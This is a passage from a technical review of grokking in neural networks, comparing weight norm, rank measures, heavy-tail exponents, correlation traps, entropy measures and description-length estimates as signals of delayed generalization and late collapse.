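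Weight decay alone could not solve the sparse problem because it led to the solution with nearly the smallest ordinary norm, which spreads the values over many entries. When the starting weights were large, the error on the true solution still dropped abruptly late in training, as the norm fell, but it then levelled off with the model's solution still wrong. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", and it can occur even when there are too few measurements for the model to recover the correct solution. A sudden improvement and a falling norm can therefore appear together when the model has not found the correct solution.

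These tasks are linear, but both alternative penalties produced grokking in a neural network trained on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97. Weaker penalties or lower learning rates lengthened the delay. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary norm did not fall steadily after memorization, and even increased without harming test accuracy.

A network also does not always need an explicit penalty. When Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues wrote each unknown number in the sparse problem as a product of several weights and started from small values, gradient descent favoured sparse solutions without one. A researcher who tracks only the ordinary norm may therefore be tracking a quantity that training is not reducing.

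### The norm as an alarm

Even in networks with weight decay, the norm gives little warning. In the single-author preprint *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) tested an alarm that goes off when the norm falls below 75% of its value at step 3,000. Golwala sums the norms of the separate weight arrays instead of taking one norm over all weights, but this sum also falls as the weights shrink. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm went off 200 to 900 steps (mean 450) after test accuracy passed 95%. It was also late for addition and division, and for transformers with one, two and four layers.

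The one exception was a task that combines permutations of five objects, where the alarm came at step 7,600 and the network grokked at step 20,200. This was a single run, and the 12,600-step lead may only show that the norm had begun to fall after memorization. Golwala's comparison also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A threshold above 75% would have produced earlier alarms, but perhaps also more false ones.

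A more basic obstacle is that the norm changes slowly. In Truong and colleagues' runs for p = 59, it fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 while test accuracy rose from 0.8 to 0.95. Changing the amount of training data shifted the norm at grokking by twice that amount. A network with a norm of 55 can therefore have accuracy that is still climbing or has already passed 0.9.

Golwala describes the falling norm as a consequence of grokking, while the clamp experiment shows that the norm can affect when grokking happens. These findings are compatible. The norm can control when the transition happens and still change too slowly to signal it. This control is reliable only where the norm sets the scale of the network's outputs, which is why LayerNorm weakens it so much.

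## Does the rank of weights and embeddings fall as the network generalizes, or afterwards?

The *rank* of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, so doubling every singular value doubles the weight norm but leaves the rank unchanged.

Modular addition gives a reason to expect low rank in a network that has grokked. Each frequency in the Fourier solution needs one direction for its sine and one for its cosine, so the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network need only ten directions. An embedding of 113 numbers can span up to 113. Most studies find that rank falls in networks that grok, but their results differ on whether it falls with the jump in test accuracy or long afterwards.

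### Ways of counting directions

The *exact rank* of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is little use here because training rarely shrinks a singular value exactly to zero. Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares, gives weak directions less weight. In the earlier example with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large share adds 0.030 to the entropy and the three small ones together add 0.138. The effective rank is e^0.168, or about 1.18, while the exact rank is 4.

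Researchers also use three related measures:

- *Stable rank* is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one.
- The *participation ratio* is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers.
- A variant of effective rank uses the shares of the squared singular values, which makes weak directions count even less.

All these measures agree when the singular values are equal, but they can differ greatly for a matrix with one strong direction and many weak ones, such as the invented matrix in the last column.

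| Measure | Four equal values | Shares 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | One value of 10, fifty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 | 51 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 1.18 | 41 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 4 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

The rank of a weight matrix also differs from the dimension of the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce for particular inputs. A matrix of rank 100 still produces activations along a single line if all its inputs lie on a line. Activations on a curve can span more directions than their *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate each point. Points on a circle span two directions but have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the angle alone locates each of them.

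### Low rank and the drop in test loss

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracked the singular values of all weight matrices in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in a setup mostly taken from Nanda and colleagues. When the network was trained on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1, its test loss dropped just as the matrices began to become low-rank. With the same amount of data and no weight decay, the network neither grokked nor developed low-rank weights before training ended.

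Weight decay cannot lower the effective rank by itself, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The rank falls when the training loss keeps some directions strong while weight decay shrinks the rest. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions survive because they matter most for the loss. In larger networks for images, speech and language, they removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, and performance stayed close to that of the full network. Some compression-based measures of complexity rely on this and store only the strongest directions.

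Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), repeats the result and adds a 12-layer feed-forward network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The rank also fell as this network generalized. Yunis writes that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without sufficient weight decay. The 2024 paper claims only that neither occurs "as strongly" without it, and the experiments support this weaker claim. A network trained on 90% of the pairs without weight decay generalized and had low-rank weights from the beginning of training.

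This last network had a much higher norm than the grokked network, since many of its singular values exceeded 1, but both generalized and had a low effective rank. Rank is therefore the better marker of generalization in this comparison. However, Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might also generalize.

Rank also distinguished memorization from generalization in an experiment without grokking. Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer network on small photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network fitted its training data perfectly both times, but its inner layers had a much higher rank with random labels. Because test accuracy had no delayed jump, the experiment doesn't show whether rank falls as a grokking network generalizes or afterwards.

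The claim that low rank coincides with the drop in test loss is based on plots, which limits its precision. Yunis and colleagues averaged over three seeds that generalized at considerably different times, which blurs both curves. Yunis therefore shows a single seed for the transformer in the thesis. The workshop paper *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yunis, 2024) makes the same claim, but the three texts share a lead author and are not independent replications.

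Alignment between matrices did begin to change earlier. Each singular value of a matrix has an input direction and an output direction, and *alignment* measures how closely the directions of one matrix match those of the next. In the transformer, alignment between the embedding and the first attention matrix appeared early in training among directions with mid-sized singular values, then moved towards those with the largest. This shift did not occur in the image network, and Yunis and colleagues did not test whether it could warn of grokking in advance.

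### Onset and completion

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong disputes the claim that rank falls as the network generalizes. The main experiments use a two-layer feed-forward network on addition and multiplication modulo 59. As in the clamp experiment on the weight norm, ρ is the fixed norm divided by the network's normal norm at grokking. Truong trained six seeds at each norm level for 200,000 steps and computed the embedding's effective rank from its squared singular values.

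The procedure dates compression as follows:

1. The grokking time is the first step at which the median test accuracy across seeds reaches 0.9.
2. The *floor* is the rank during the final tenth of training.
3. The compression time is the first step after the grokking time at which the rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at grokking to the floor.

If the rank is 50 at grokking and 7 at the end, for example, compression counts as complete when the rank reaches 11.3.

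The median lag between the grokking time and the compression time was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks took to grok. Counting compression as complete at 80% shortens these lags to 11,500 and 10,500 steps, and requiring 95% lengthens them to about 25,000. The search for the compression time starts at the grokking time, so compression can never precede grokking by this definition, and only the length of the lag is informative.

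The method measures when compression is nearly complete, whereas Yunis and colleagues measure when it begins, so the same curve can support both accounts. Suppose that a network groks at step 10,000, that its rank stays at 50 until then, and that the rank afterwards halves its distance to a floor of 7 every 5,000 steps. Compression begins exactly when the network groks, but the rank takes about 16,600 more steps to reach 11.3, which is 90% of the way to the floor. This difference in definitions may explain much of the apparent contradiction.

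Even within Truong's experiments, the order of events depended on how quickly the network grokked. In the fastest addition runs, the embedding's rank at grokking was about 50. By the same measure, a random matrix of the same size (59 × 128) has a rank of about 47, so the embedding had hardly begun to compress. In the slowest runs, the rank had fallen to about 10 at grokking and ended at about 4, so most of the fall came before grokking.

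Grokking and compression also responded differently to the norm. A higher norm consistently delayed grokking, with rank correlations of 0.85 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. The norm's correlations with compression time were only 0.29 and 0.18. Truong had earlier found a correlation of 0.95 for addition with five norm levels, which suggested that one process governed both times, but that correlation disappeared with nine levels.

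### What a reading at the grokking time can hide

Two networks can seem about equally complex when their ranks are measured at grokking, but very different when measured later. In the addition task, the embeddings at ρ = 1.00 and ρ = 1.05 had ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking, and 42 and 12 by the end of training.

Truong excludes the network at ρ = 1.00 from the lag calculation because its test accuracy never reached 100%. But the accuracy levelled off near 99%, which would be high enough to meet several of the definitions of grokking used in this field. A network can therefore answer almost all unseen pairs correctly while its embedding still has a high rank.

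The rank also kept falling after grokking when Truong used ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. The median rank fell from 37 at grokking to 18 for addition, from 35 to 18 for multiplication, and from 23 to 3 for parity. The size of the drop depends on the measure. Among the runs on addition where the rank fell after grokking, the value at grokking was about 2.5 times the final value for effective rank, 2.2 times for the participation ratio, and 1.4 to 1.7 times for stable rank.

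The rank can fall again after reaching an apparent floor. In feed-forward networks with a weight decay of 0.5, the embedding had a rank of about 22 at grokking and then stayed on a plateau. Long afterwards, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. Truong checks that the rank has stopped falling before accepting a floor. This check can show that a measurement came too early, but it cannot guarantee that a network has finished changing, because a check made during the first plateau could have accepted 22 as the floor.

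### Normalization and the choice of matrix

The effect was smaller in a one-layer transformer without normalization. With a fixed norm, the embedding's rank at grokking was typically 1.34 times its final value, and the unembedding's rank was 1.48 times its final value. For the output weights of the feed-forward block, the factor reached 3.6 at the lowest norm. The median lag was about 27,000 steps, or 0.63 of the grokking time. These figures come from fewer runs, since Truong used three seeds per norm level and only 16 of the 21 runs reached a test accuracy of 0.9.

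To find out what determines the lag, Truong measured how much of the compression was complete at grokking. If r₀ is the rank at the start, r_g the rank at grokking and r_f the final rank, this share is

(r₀ − r_g)/(r₀ − r_f).

The share of the total fall in rank that had occurred by grokking was 0.87 for a transformer without LayerNorm, 0.25 for the same transformer with LayerNorm, and 0.66 for the feed-forward network. If the rank fell from 50 to 10 overall, a share of 0.87 would mean a rank of about 15 at grokking, and a share of 0.25 would mean a rank of 40.

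This result may resolve another part of the disagreement. Yunis and colleagues used the architecture of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which has no LayerNorm. In the corresponding network in Truong's comparison, most of the compression was also complete by the time the network grokked. The comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps per run, so the direction of the LayerNorm effect is more certain than its size.

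The reason for the effect is unknown. LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, which might allow it to answer correctly while its embedding is still complicated. Truong tested this by normalizing only the scale of the embedded inputs, and decided beforehand to accept the explanation only if, among other things, the share of compression complete at grokking fell below 0.40. It was 0.90, so insensitivity to the scale of the embedding does not explain the delay.

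Whether the rank appears to fall also depends on which matrix is measured. Truong, AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* that the rank of the embedding stayed largely stable while the ranks of the first layer and of the product of the two matrices fell, so tracking only the embedding would miss the change. This can happen because the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either matrix. If the first layer responds to only ten of the embedding's directions, the network effectively works with ten, however many others the embedding still contains.

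Weak weight decay may explain why the other directions remained. AlQuabeh and colleagues used weight decay between 0.001 and 0.005. With a learning rate of 0.001, even 0.005 would take about 140,000 steps to halve a weight that the training loss does not sustain. Truong considers the discrepancy unresolved because the experiments use different primes, architectures and training methods.

Attention matrices also keep changing after grokking. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the gap between their two largest singular values was small at grokking and kept growing long afterwards.

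### Activations and the shape of the embedding

The rank of the activations does not always fall steadily. *Deep Grokking* (2024) examined a 12-layer feed-forward network whose test accuracy could rise in several stages, which often matched a fall, a rise and a second fall in the rank. The paper proposes this rank as a more promising indicator of generalization than the weight norm. But this pattern makes the rank harder to use as a warning, because it could cross a single threshold during the first fall.

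Truong reports that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) observed a related pattern in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*. In their slower-grokking runs on modular division, the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations rose briefly as generalization began, then fell below its earlier plateau. The rise coincides with the onset of generalization and the fall comes later, so whether this measure is coincident or lagging depends on which change a researcher treats as characteristic. Brown and colleagues interpret the pattern as the network escaping a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights increases the loss.

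In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated each number's row in the embedding as a point and studied the shape of the resulting cloud with *persistent homology*, a method that detects loops and holes. The method grows a ball around every point and records the range of ball sizes over which the balls surround a hole. Points arranged in a circle surround a large hole that persists over a wide range, whereas accidental gaps in a random cloud soon close.

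According to Truong, Tang and colleagues found that the persistence of loops rose sharply at generalization. The loop became visible only after the local intrinsic dimension of the embedding had fallen. When they compared the accuracy and persistence curves at different time shifts, they found that accuracy led by about 1,000 steps.

That lag is much shorter than the roughly 20,000 steps that Truong gives for rank compression, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks and models and use different definitions of lag. Matching whole curves usually gives a shorter delay than measuring the time until 90% of a slow fall is complete. Measuring both quantities in the same runs would show whether the loop appears before the rank settles.

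### Forcing the rank down

If low rank helps produce generalization, lowering the rank directly should speed up grokking. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues had already produced grokking by penalizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In a preliminary draft, *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) applied a similar penalty to a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97.

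Ordinary weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, while low-rank decay subtracts the same amount from each. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 4 and 1. Multiplying both by 0.5 gives 2 and 0.5, so their ratio stays the same. Subtracting 1 from both gives 3 and 0, which reduces the rank from 2 to 1.

Li argues that this difference is especially important in networks that normalize their *queries* and *keys*, the lists of numbers that attention compares to determine which inputs to combine. In these networks, shrinking the matrices that produce the queries and keys does not change the network's answers. So once the network has memorized its training data and the loss is almost flat, ordinary weight decay can no longer simplify these matrices directly. Low-rank decay can still change the relative sizes of the matrices' singular values.

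With 40% of the pairs used for training, low-rank decay reduced the rank of the query and key matrices from about 35 to 3 within the first 500 steps, and test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary weight decay, the rank stayed at about 25 and test accuracy remained below 50% over the same period. Li calls this quantity "effective rank", but it is stable rank, so the values are not comparable with Truong's.

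In this experiment, rank clearly fell before the network generalized. A fall in rank would still be a poor predictor of generalization, because the penalty lowers rank directly and could do so in a network that never generalizes. Li states that the order of events does not establish a causal link between low rank and generalization.

The comparison may also exaggerate the advantage of low-rank decay. The strongest ordinary weight decay in Li's sweep was 0.05, compared with 1 in the standard experiment. Ordinary weight decay also acted on nearly all weights, whereas low-rank decay acted only on the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the type of penalty was not the only difference between the two conditions. Li reports no results from repeated seeds, and some settings produced oscillating ranks and sudden spikes in the gradient. A more direct test would hold the rank fixed at several levels,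 as Truong and colleagues did with the weight norm, and measure the grokking time at each.

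## What do the distributions of weights and singular values show?

Some measures describe the shape of a distribution rather than size or rank. For example, they measure how quickly large singular values become rare or how unevenly a layer's weights vary in size. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from similar versions of one small experiment on handwritten digits, run by several researchers.

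### The heavy-tail exponent

The *heavy-tail exponent*, written α (alpha), describes how common very large eigenvalues are in a layer. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, computed it with WeightWatcher, a program that Martin wrote. The program needs only the weights, not the training or test data. For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, it works as follows:

1. It forms the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N, which records how similar the columns of W are to each other.
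2. It computes the eigenvalues of X. Each is the square of a singular value of W, divided by N.
3. It chooses a cutoff λ_min above which the eigenvalues best match a power law. These eigenvalues form the tail.
4. It fits the power law, under which the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α).

A small α means a heavy tail. With α = 4, only one in 1,000 eigenvalues in the tail is more than ten times the cutoff, but with α = 2, one in ten is. Doubling every weight leaves α unchanged, so α, like effective rank, does not depend on the weight norm.

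If the weights were independent random numbers, the eigenvalues would follow the *Marchenko–Pastur distribution*, which has a sharp upper edge. For a large square matrix with entries of variance 1, this edge is at 4. Training makes the weights correlated, which pushes some eigenvalues past the edge.

Martin and Mahoney's theory of *heavy-tailed self-regularization* interprets alpha like this:

- Above 5 or 6, the layer is still close to random.
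- Between 2 and 5 or 6, the layer has learned useful correlations, and 2 is the ideal value.
- Below 2, the layer has overfitted its training data.

The upper limit is loose because it depends on the shape of the matrix. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) gives the healthy range as 2 to 4. Prakash and Martin also caution that alpha does not guarantee performance, since some well-trained networks have layers with values far above 2.

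The fit is very sensitive to the cutoff. For n eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

If a layer's largest eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a cutoff of 1 gives an alpha of 1.7 and a cutoff of 4 gives 2.4. The same layer could therefore count as overfitted or as nearly ideal. WeightWatcher chooses the cutoff automatically, which prevents researchers from picking a convenient one but does not make the estimate less sensitive to the cutoff. The layers in the experiments below have at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, and only some of these belong to the tail.

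### Alpha on handwritten digits

Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer feed-forward network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They multiplied the usual starting weights by eight, which delays generalization, and used no weight decay in the main experiment. Training accuracy levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy rose after about step 100,000 and peaked around step one million.

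They then kept training until step ten million. Test accuracy fell to about 0.5 while training accuracy stayed perfect, a collapse that Prakash and Martin call *anti-grokking*. They extended the work in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which describes the collapse as a return to chance, although chance accuracy with ten digits is about 0.1.

Alpha fell throughout:

| Layer | Step 100,000, before grokking | Step one million, peak test accuracy | Step ten million, after the collapse |
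|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

At peak test accuracy, the average was 2.9, although the text of the 2026 paper says it was about 2. The second layer was already within the theory's good range before the network generalized. Prakash and Martin conclude that before grokking, only some layers have learned enough structure, while at least one is still close to random.

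With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed high. Alpha also levelled off, at around 2.

Prakash and Martin report accuracy, norm and alpha together for another run, in which they multiplied the starting weights by four. The table gives averages within each phase. The last column counts *correlation traps*, a type of unusually large eigenvalue explained below.

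| Phase | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Alpha | Traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100 to 50,000 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 17.5 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Grokking | 50,000 to 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Collapse | After 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 27.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The norm hardly changed between the first two phases, while alpha fell by more than half. But average training accuracy also rose from 0.73 to 1.00, so part of the fall in alpha may be due to the network fitting its training data. In this run, the norm then rose by almost two thirds during the collapse.

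### Correlation traps

Alpha describes correlations between weights, but a few extremely large weights can also produce large eigenvalues. To detect such weights, WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling destroys the correlations but keeps the size of every weight, so the eigenvalues should follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. An eigenvalue that still lies far beyond that distribution's upper edge is called a *correlation trap*.

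A single large weight can be enough to push an eigenvalue past the edge of the random spectrum, wherever the shuffle puts that weight. In a 200 × 200 matrix, a weight more than about 28 times the typical size is large enough. After the collapse, Prakash and Martin found first-layer weights as extreme as −14.8, while most weights in that layer remained near zero.

The 2026 paper reports no traps at step 100,000 or at peak test accuracy in the run without weight decay. After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. When displayed as an image, the strongest direction in the first layer looked like a smooth ring at peak accuracy and like the digit 8 after the collapse. Prakash and Martin interpret this change as the network memorizing particular training images.

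The evidence that traps cause the collapse is weaker. With weight decay, two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second, yet test accuracy fell only slightly. Treating any trap as a warning of collapse would therefore have produced a false alarm in a run that still generalized well. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about the peak, since one table lists one trap in each layer and another lists none in the first layer.

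Prakash and Martin also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with p = 113 for far longer than usual, and test accuracy again fell. It averaged 0.40 before grokking, 0.97 during grokking and 0.68 in the collapse that followed. As on MNIST, the average number of traps per matrix rose in the collapse, from zero in the first two phases to 4.9.

Alpha, by contrast, averaged 4.1 before grokking, 2.0 during grokking and 3.9 in the collapse, so a value near 4 could mean either that the network had not yet generalized or that it no longer did. The cutoff of 2 also failed. Four of the eight matrices had an alpha below 2 during grokking, when the network answered almost all unseen pairs correctly, and none had one below 2 in the collapse.

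Prakash and Martin think the values in the collapse may be unreliable, because in this network the power law extends over the whole spectrum instead of just the tail, and because traps distort the fit. They also describe the network as overfitted in every phase, including when it generalized, which is hard to reconcile with a test accuracy of 0.97.

The Fourier structure of the embedding shows this collapse more clearly. Prakash and Martin measured how much of the embedding's variation belonged to each frequency. In the networks they examined, the three main frequencies accounted for 28% of the variation before grokking, 89% during grokking and 12% in the collapse. The late networks had therefore lost much of the concentration that came with generalization. Like restricted loss, however, this measure requires knowing how the network solves the task.

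### Three measures for real-world data

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, had earlier proposed three measures as alternatives to the weight norm.

*Activation sparsity* is the share of a layer's activations that fall below a threshold τ. For D training examples and n neurons, it is

S = (number of activations below τ) / (D × n).

If 150 of 200 neurons are inactive on average, the sparsity is 0.75.

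*Absolute weight entropy* applies the formula for entropy to the absolute values of a layer's weights:

H(W) = −Σ |w| log |w|.

*Approximate local circuit complexity* measures how much the network's answers change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. If p is the probability of an answer before the change and p′ its probability afterwards, the measure is

Σ p log(p/p′),

summed over all training examples and possible answers. If the probabilities of two answers change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the example contributes 0.23. A change to 0.85 and 0.15 contributes only 0.01. The measure therefore captures robustness to damage, which Golechha takes as a sign of stable internal representations.

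Golechha tested the measures on MNIST with the same type of network, a weight decay of 0.01 and 100,000 training steps. Activation sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose. Absolute weight entropy stayed flat while the network overfitted and fell sharply as it generalized. Local circuit complexity was low once the network generalized.

In Golechha's account, only activation sparsity changed before test accuracy did. It levelled off, which is hard to use as a warning because a researcher can recognize a plateau only after it has lasted for some time. Golechha also does not state the threshold τ or a lead time.

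In a second version of the experiment, Golechha subtracted a tiny multiple of the sum of squared weights from the loss, which rewarded larger weights. The network still grokked, although its norm kept rising. Golechha concludes that the norm does not cause grokking, but one run with a rising norm cannot rule out that the norm affects timing in other networks, such as the one in Truong and colleagues' clamp experiment.

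The evidence from IMDb, a collection of film reviews, is more limited. Golechha trained a network that reads text in sequence and plotted all the measures on a common scale. The norm fell in this experiment too, so the result doesn't show that the new measures do better.

Other work also suggests that sparsity changes at the onset of grokking rather than before it. According to *Two Speeds of Learning*, Merrill and colleagues found in 2023 that the weights contributing to a network's output became sparse at the onset of grokking. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a physical model of interacting magnetic spins, sparsity rose when the network had both weight decay and large starting weights. With ordinary starting weights and no weight decay, sparsity stayed constant and the network did not grok. These settings could therefore be responsible for both the rise in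 sparsity and the grokking.

### Is absolute weight entropy an entropy?

Golechha acknowledges that the weights do not form a probability distribution, but does not divide them by their sum to make them one. The resulting quantity therefore depends on the size of the weights as well as on how evenly they are spread. Two equal weights give 0.69 if each is 0.5, zero if each is 1 and −2.8 if each is 2, whereas a true entropy of this kind can't be negative.

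Golechha's network has about 199,000 weights, so the entropy of their normalized sizes also can't exceed 12.2, the natural logarithm of that number. But the plotted values are between about 8,000 and 12,000.

The dependence on size may explain part of Golechha's main result. For weights spread evenly between −a and a, Golechha shows that each contributes on average

a/4 − (a/2) log a.

This expression is largest when a is about 0.61. If the second layer's 40,000 weights start from the default values that Prakash and Martin used, multiplied by eight, a is about 0.57, almost exactly at this maximum. Making all the weights either larger or smaller then lowers the measure:

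| All weights multiplied by | Absolute weight entropy | Entropy after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 12,100 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 8,500 | 10.4 |

Golechha found that absolute weight entropy fell whether the norm was shrinking or growing, and concluded that entropy tracks generalization better than the norm does. But a change in scale could produce the same pattern without the weights becoming more concentrated. The weights do not all change by the same factor, so the shape of their distribution may have changed too. Dividing the weights by their sum would separate the effect of scale from the effect of shape.

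### Gradient entropy

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, applied the same formula to the entries g of the gradient:

H(G) = −Σ |g| log |g|.

In a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97, this *absolute gradient entropy* rose as training accuracy rose and fell as test accuracy rose. The pattern appeared with ordinary training and with two methods that speed up grokking. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as the network first building complicated features and then compressing them.

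Gradient entropy has the same flaw as absolute weight entropy. When the entries of a gradient are small, it mostly reflects their size. For example, doubling an entry from 0.001 to 0.002 increases its contribution by 80%. A fall in gradient entropy may therefore mean only that the gradients became smaller.

Zhou and colleagues' method, NeuralGrok, uses a small helper network to transform each gradient and then fixes its overall length. The entropy of the original gradients spiked sharply around step 500, while that of the transformed gradients changed smoothly. This fits the idea that the gradients' overall size caused the spike, but the helper network also changes the relative sizes of the entries, so the comparison does not show which change removed the spike.

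Even if the reported result is right, gradient entropy changes while test accuracy is rising, so it is a coincident measure. Zhou and colleagues do not report how long before the grokking time the entropy begins to fall.

### Which measures detect the late collapse?

Anti-grokking is a useful test because a measure that only tracks training time will keep moving in the same direction when generalization fails. Prakash and Martin computed Golechha's three measures and the weight norm in their own MNIST runs.

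Without weight decay, the norm rose throughout training. Activation sparsity also rose during grokking and the collapse, apart from a slight dip near peak test accuracy. The same dip occurred with weight decay, but no severe collapse followed. Absolute weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, which Golechha would interpret as a sign of better generalization. Local circuit complexity stayed low, apart from some noise at the end.

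Prakash and Martin conclude that these measures follow grokking but do not identify the collapse. Yet alpha also moved in only one direction in these runs, from 4.0 to 2.9 to 1.1. Alpha distinguishes grokking from the collapse only because it has a fixed cutoff of 2 from theory, whereas activation sparsity has no such cutoff. The modular addition results show that this cutoff does not hold for every network.

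Some late drops in test accuracy are temporary. In Zhou and colleagues' ordinary training runs, test accuracy repeatedly swung between nearly 100% and less than 5% after the network had generalized. Researchers who examine only a few saved networks could mistake such a swing for anti-grokking.

Independent evidence on alpha is mixed. Preen and Smith trained 44 feed-forward networks on each of two datasets and tested whether an attacker could tell which examples a network had trained on. These were not grokking experiments, but such attacks tend to succeed when a network has memorized its data. Alpha had almost no correlation with overall attack success on images (−0.08) and a positive correlation on tabular data (0.61). When the attacker could wrongly identify very few examples as training data, alpha correlated negatively with success on both datasets (about −0.36). This fits the theory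 somewhat better, but the correlation is weak.

### Does alpha give any warning?

The evidence does not establish that alpha leads grokking. Prakash and Martin say that alpha falls sharply as test accuracy rises, but they place the fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and most of the rise after step 100,000. Taken literally, these ranges would mean that alpha leads. However, alpha had already begun to fall as the network fitted its training data, so an early fall could reflect memorization. Prakash and Martin report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate for grokking.

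It is also uncertain whether alpha falls below 2 before or after test accuracy collapses. In their 2025 paper, Prakash and Martin write that alpha fell below 2 before and during the drop in accuracy. In their 2026 paper, they put the crossing just after the drop, though they still call alpha an early warning. If the later account is right, alpha is a lagging measure of the collapse. They now rely mainly on correlation traps, which became numerous as the collapse began. One spectrum from shortly before the collapse contains a single large trap, so traps might give some warning, but the papers do not measure how much.

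## Does the network become more compressible when it groks?

The weight norm, the rank and the heavy-tail exponent each measure one kind of simplicity. A network could also be simple because its weights need few digits or because the same pattern of weights recurs in many places. Description length covers all these kinds in principle, since any regularity in the weights allows a shorter description.

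### Kolmogorov complexity and description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints s and then stops. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because the program needs only an instruction to print a one and the number of repetitions, which can be written in about 20 bits. For a million random zeros and ones, no program is much shorter than the string itself, so the complexity is about a million bits.

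No procedure can compute K(s) for every string s, but the length of any program that prints s is an upper limit on K(s). A compressed file together with its decompressor is one such program. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) calls K "upper semicomputable", meaning that estimates can approach it from above.

The principle of minimum description length applies this idea to models. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the total length as

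L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits for the model M and L(D | M) is the number for the data D given the model. If a network moves from a lookup table to a rule while its training loss stays near zero, L(M) should fall.

An alternative, *prequential coding*, depends on the learning algorithm and doesn't require a description of the model. It gives a code length for a whole training procedure, so it is less suitable for tracking a network from step to step.

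### Why the size of the raw file says little

DeMoss and colleagues tried the obvious way to estimate L(M), compressing the saved weights with a common program called bzip2, and found that the compressed size hardly changed during training. It dipped slightly for the regularized networks around step 1,000, when they generalized, but the change was too small to notice relative to the size of the whole file.

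A network's raw weights compress poorly because they contain a lot of random noise, which cannot be compressed. The weights start as random numbers, and training leaves much of that randomness in place and adds more. A one-layer transformer of the size that DeMoss and colleagues use has roughly 226,000 weights, which take up 7.2 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. That is over 400 times the 17,400 bits needed for a lookup table of the 2,550 training pairs. Most of the weights' bits record digits that barely affect the network's answers.

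No general method can remove the noise, because no procedure can decide whether a given string is random. DeMoss and colleagues therefore use the loss to determine which details matter. They compare this to JPEG, which shrinks photographs by discarding details people do not notice.

### Compressing a network with some loss of detail

Their algorithm searches for the smallest file that describes a network with nearly the same training loss. It tries many pairs of settings, τ and Δ, and does the following for each pair:

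1. It keeps each matrix's largest singular values until their shares of the total add up to at least τ.
2. It rounds all remaining numbers to the nearest multiple of Δ.
3. It computes the loss of the simplified network on the training data and rejects the network unless this loss differs from the original by less than a tolerance ε.
4. It compresses an accepted network with bzip2 and records the file size.

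Bayesian optimization, an automatic search method, chooses the next pair based on the results so far. The size of the smallest file found is the estimate of complexity.

Truncation saves space because k directions of an m × n matrix take about k(m + n) numbers to store. For a 128 × 512 matrix, 20 directions need 12,800 numbers instead of 65,536. Above 102 directions there is no saving, so the algorithm keeps the original matrix. Rounding creates repeated values, which bzip2 can compress. With Δ = 0.1, the weights 0.137, 0.062 and 0.118 all become 0.1.

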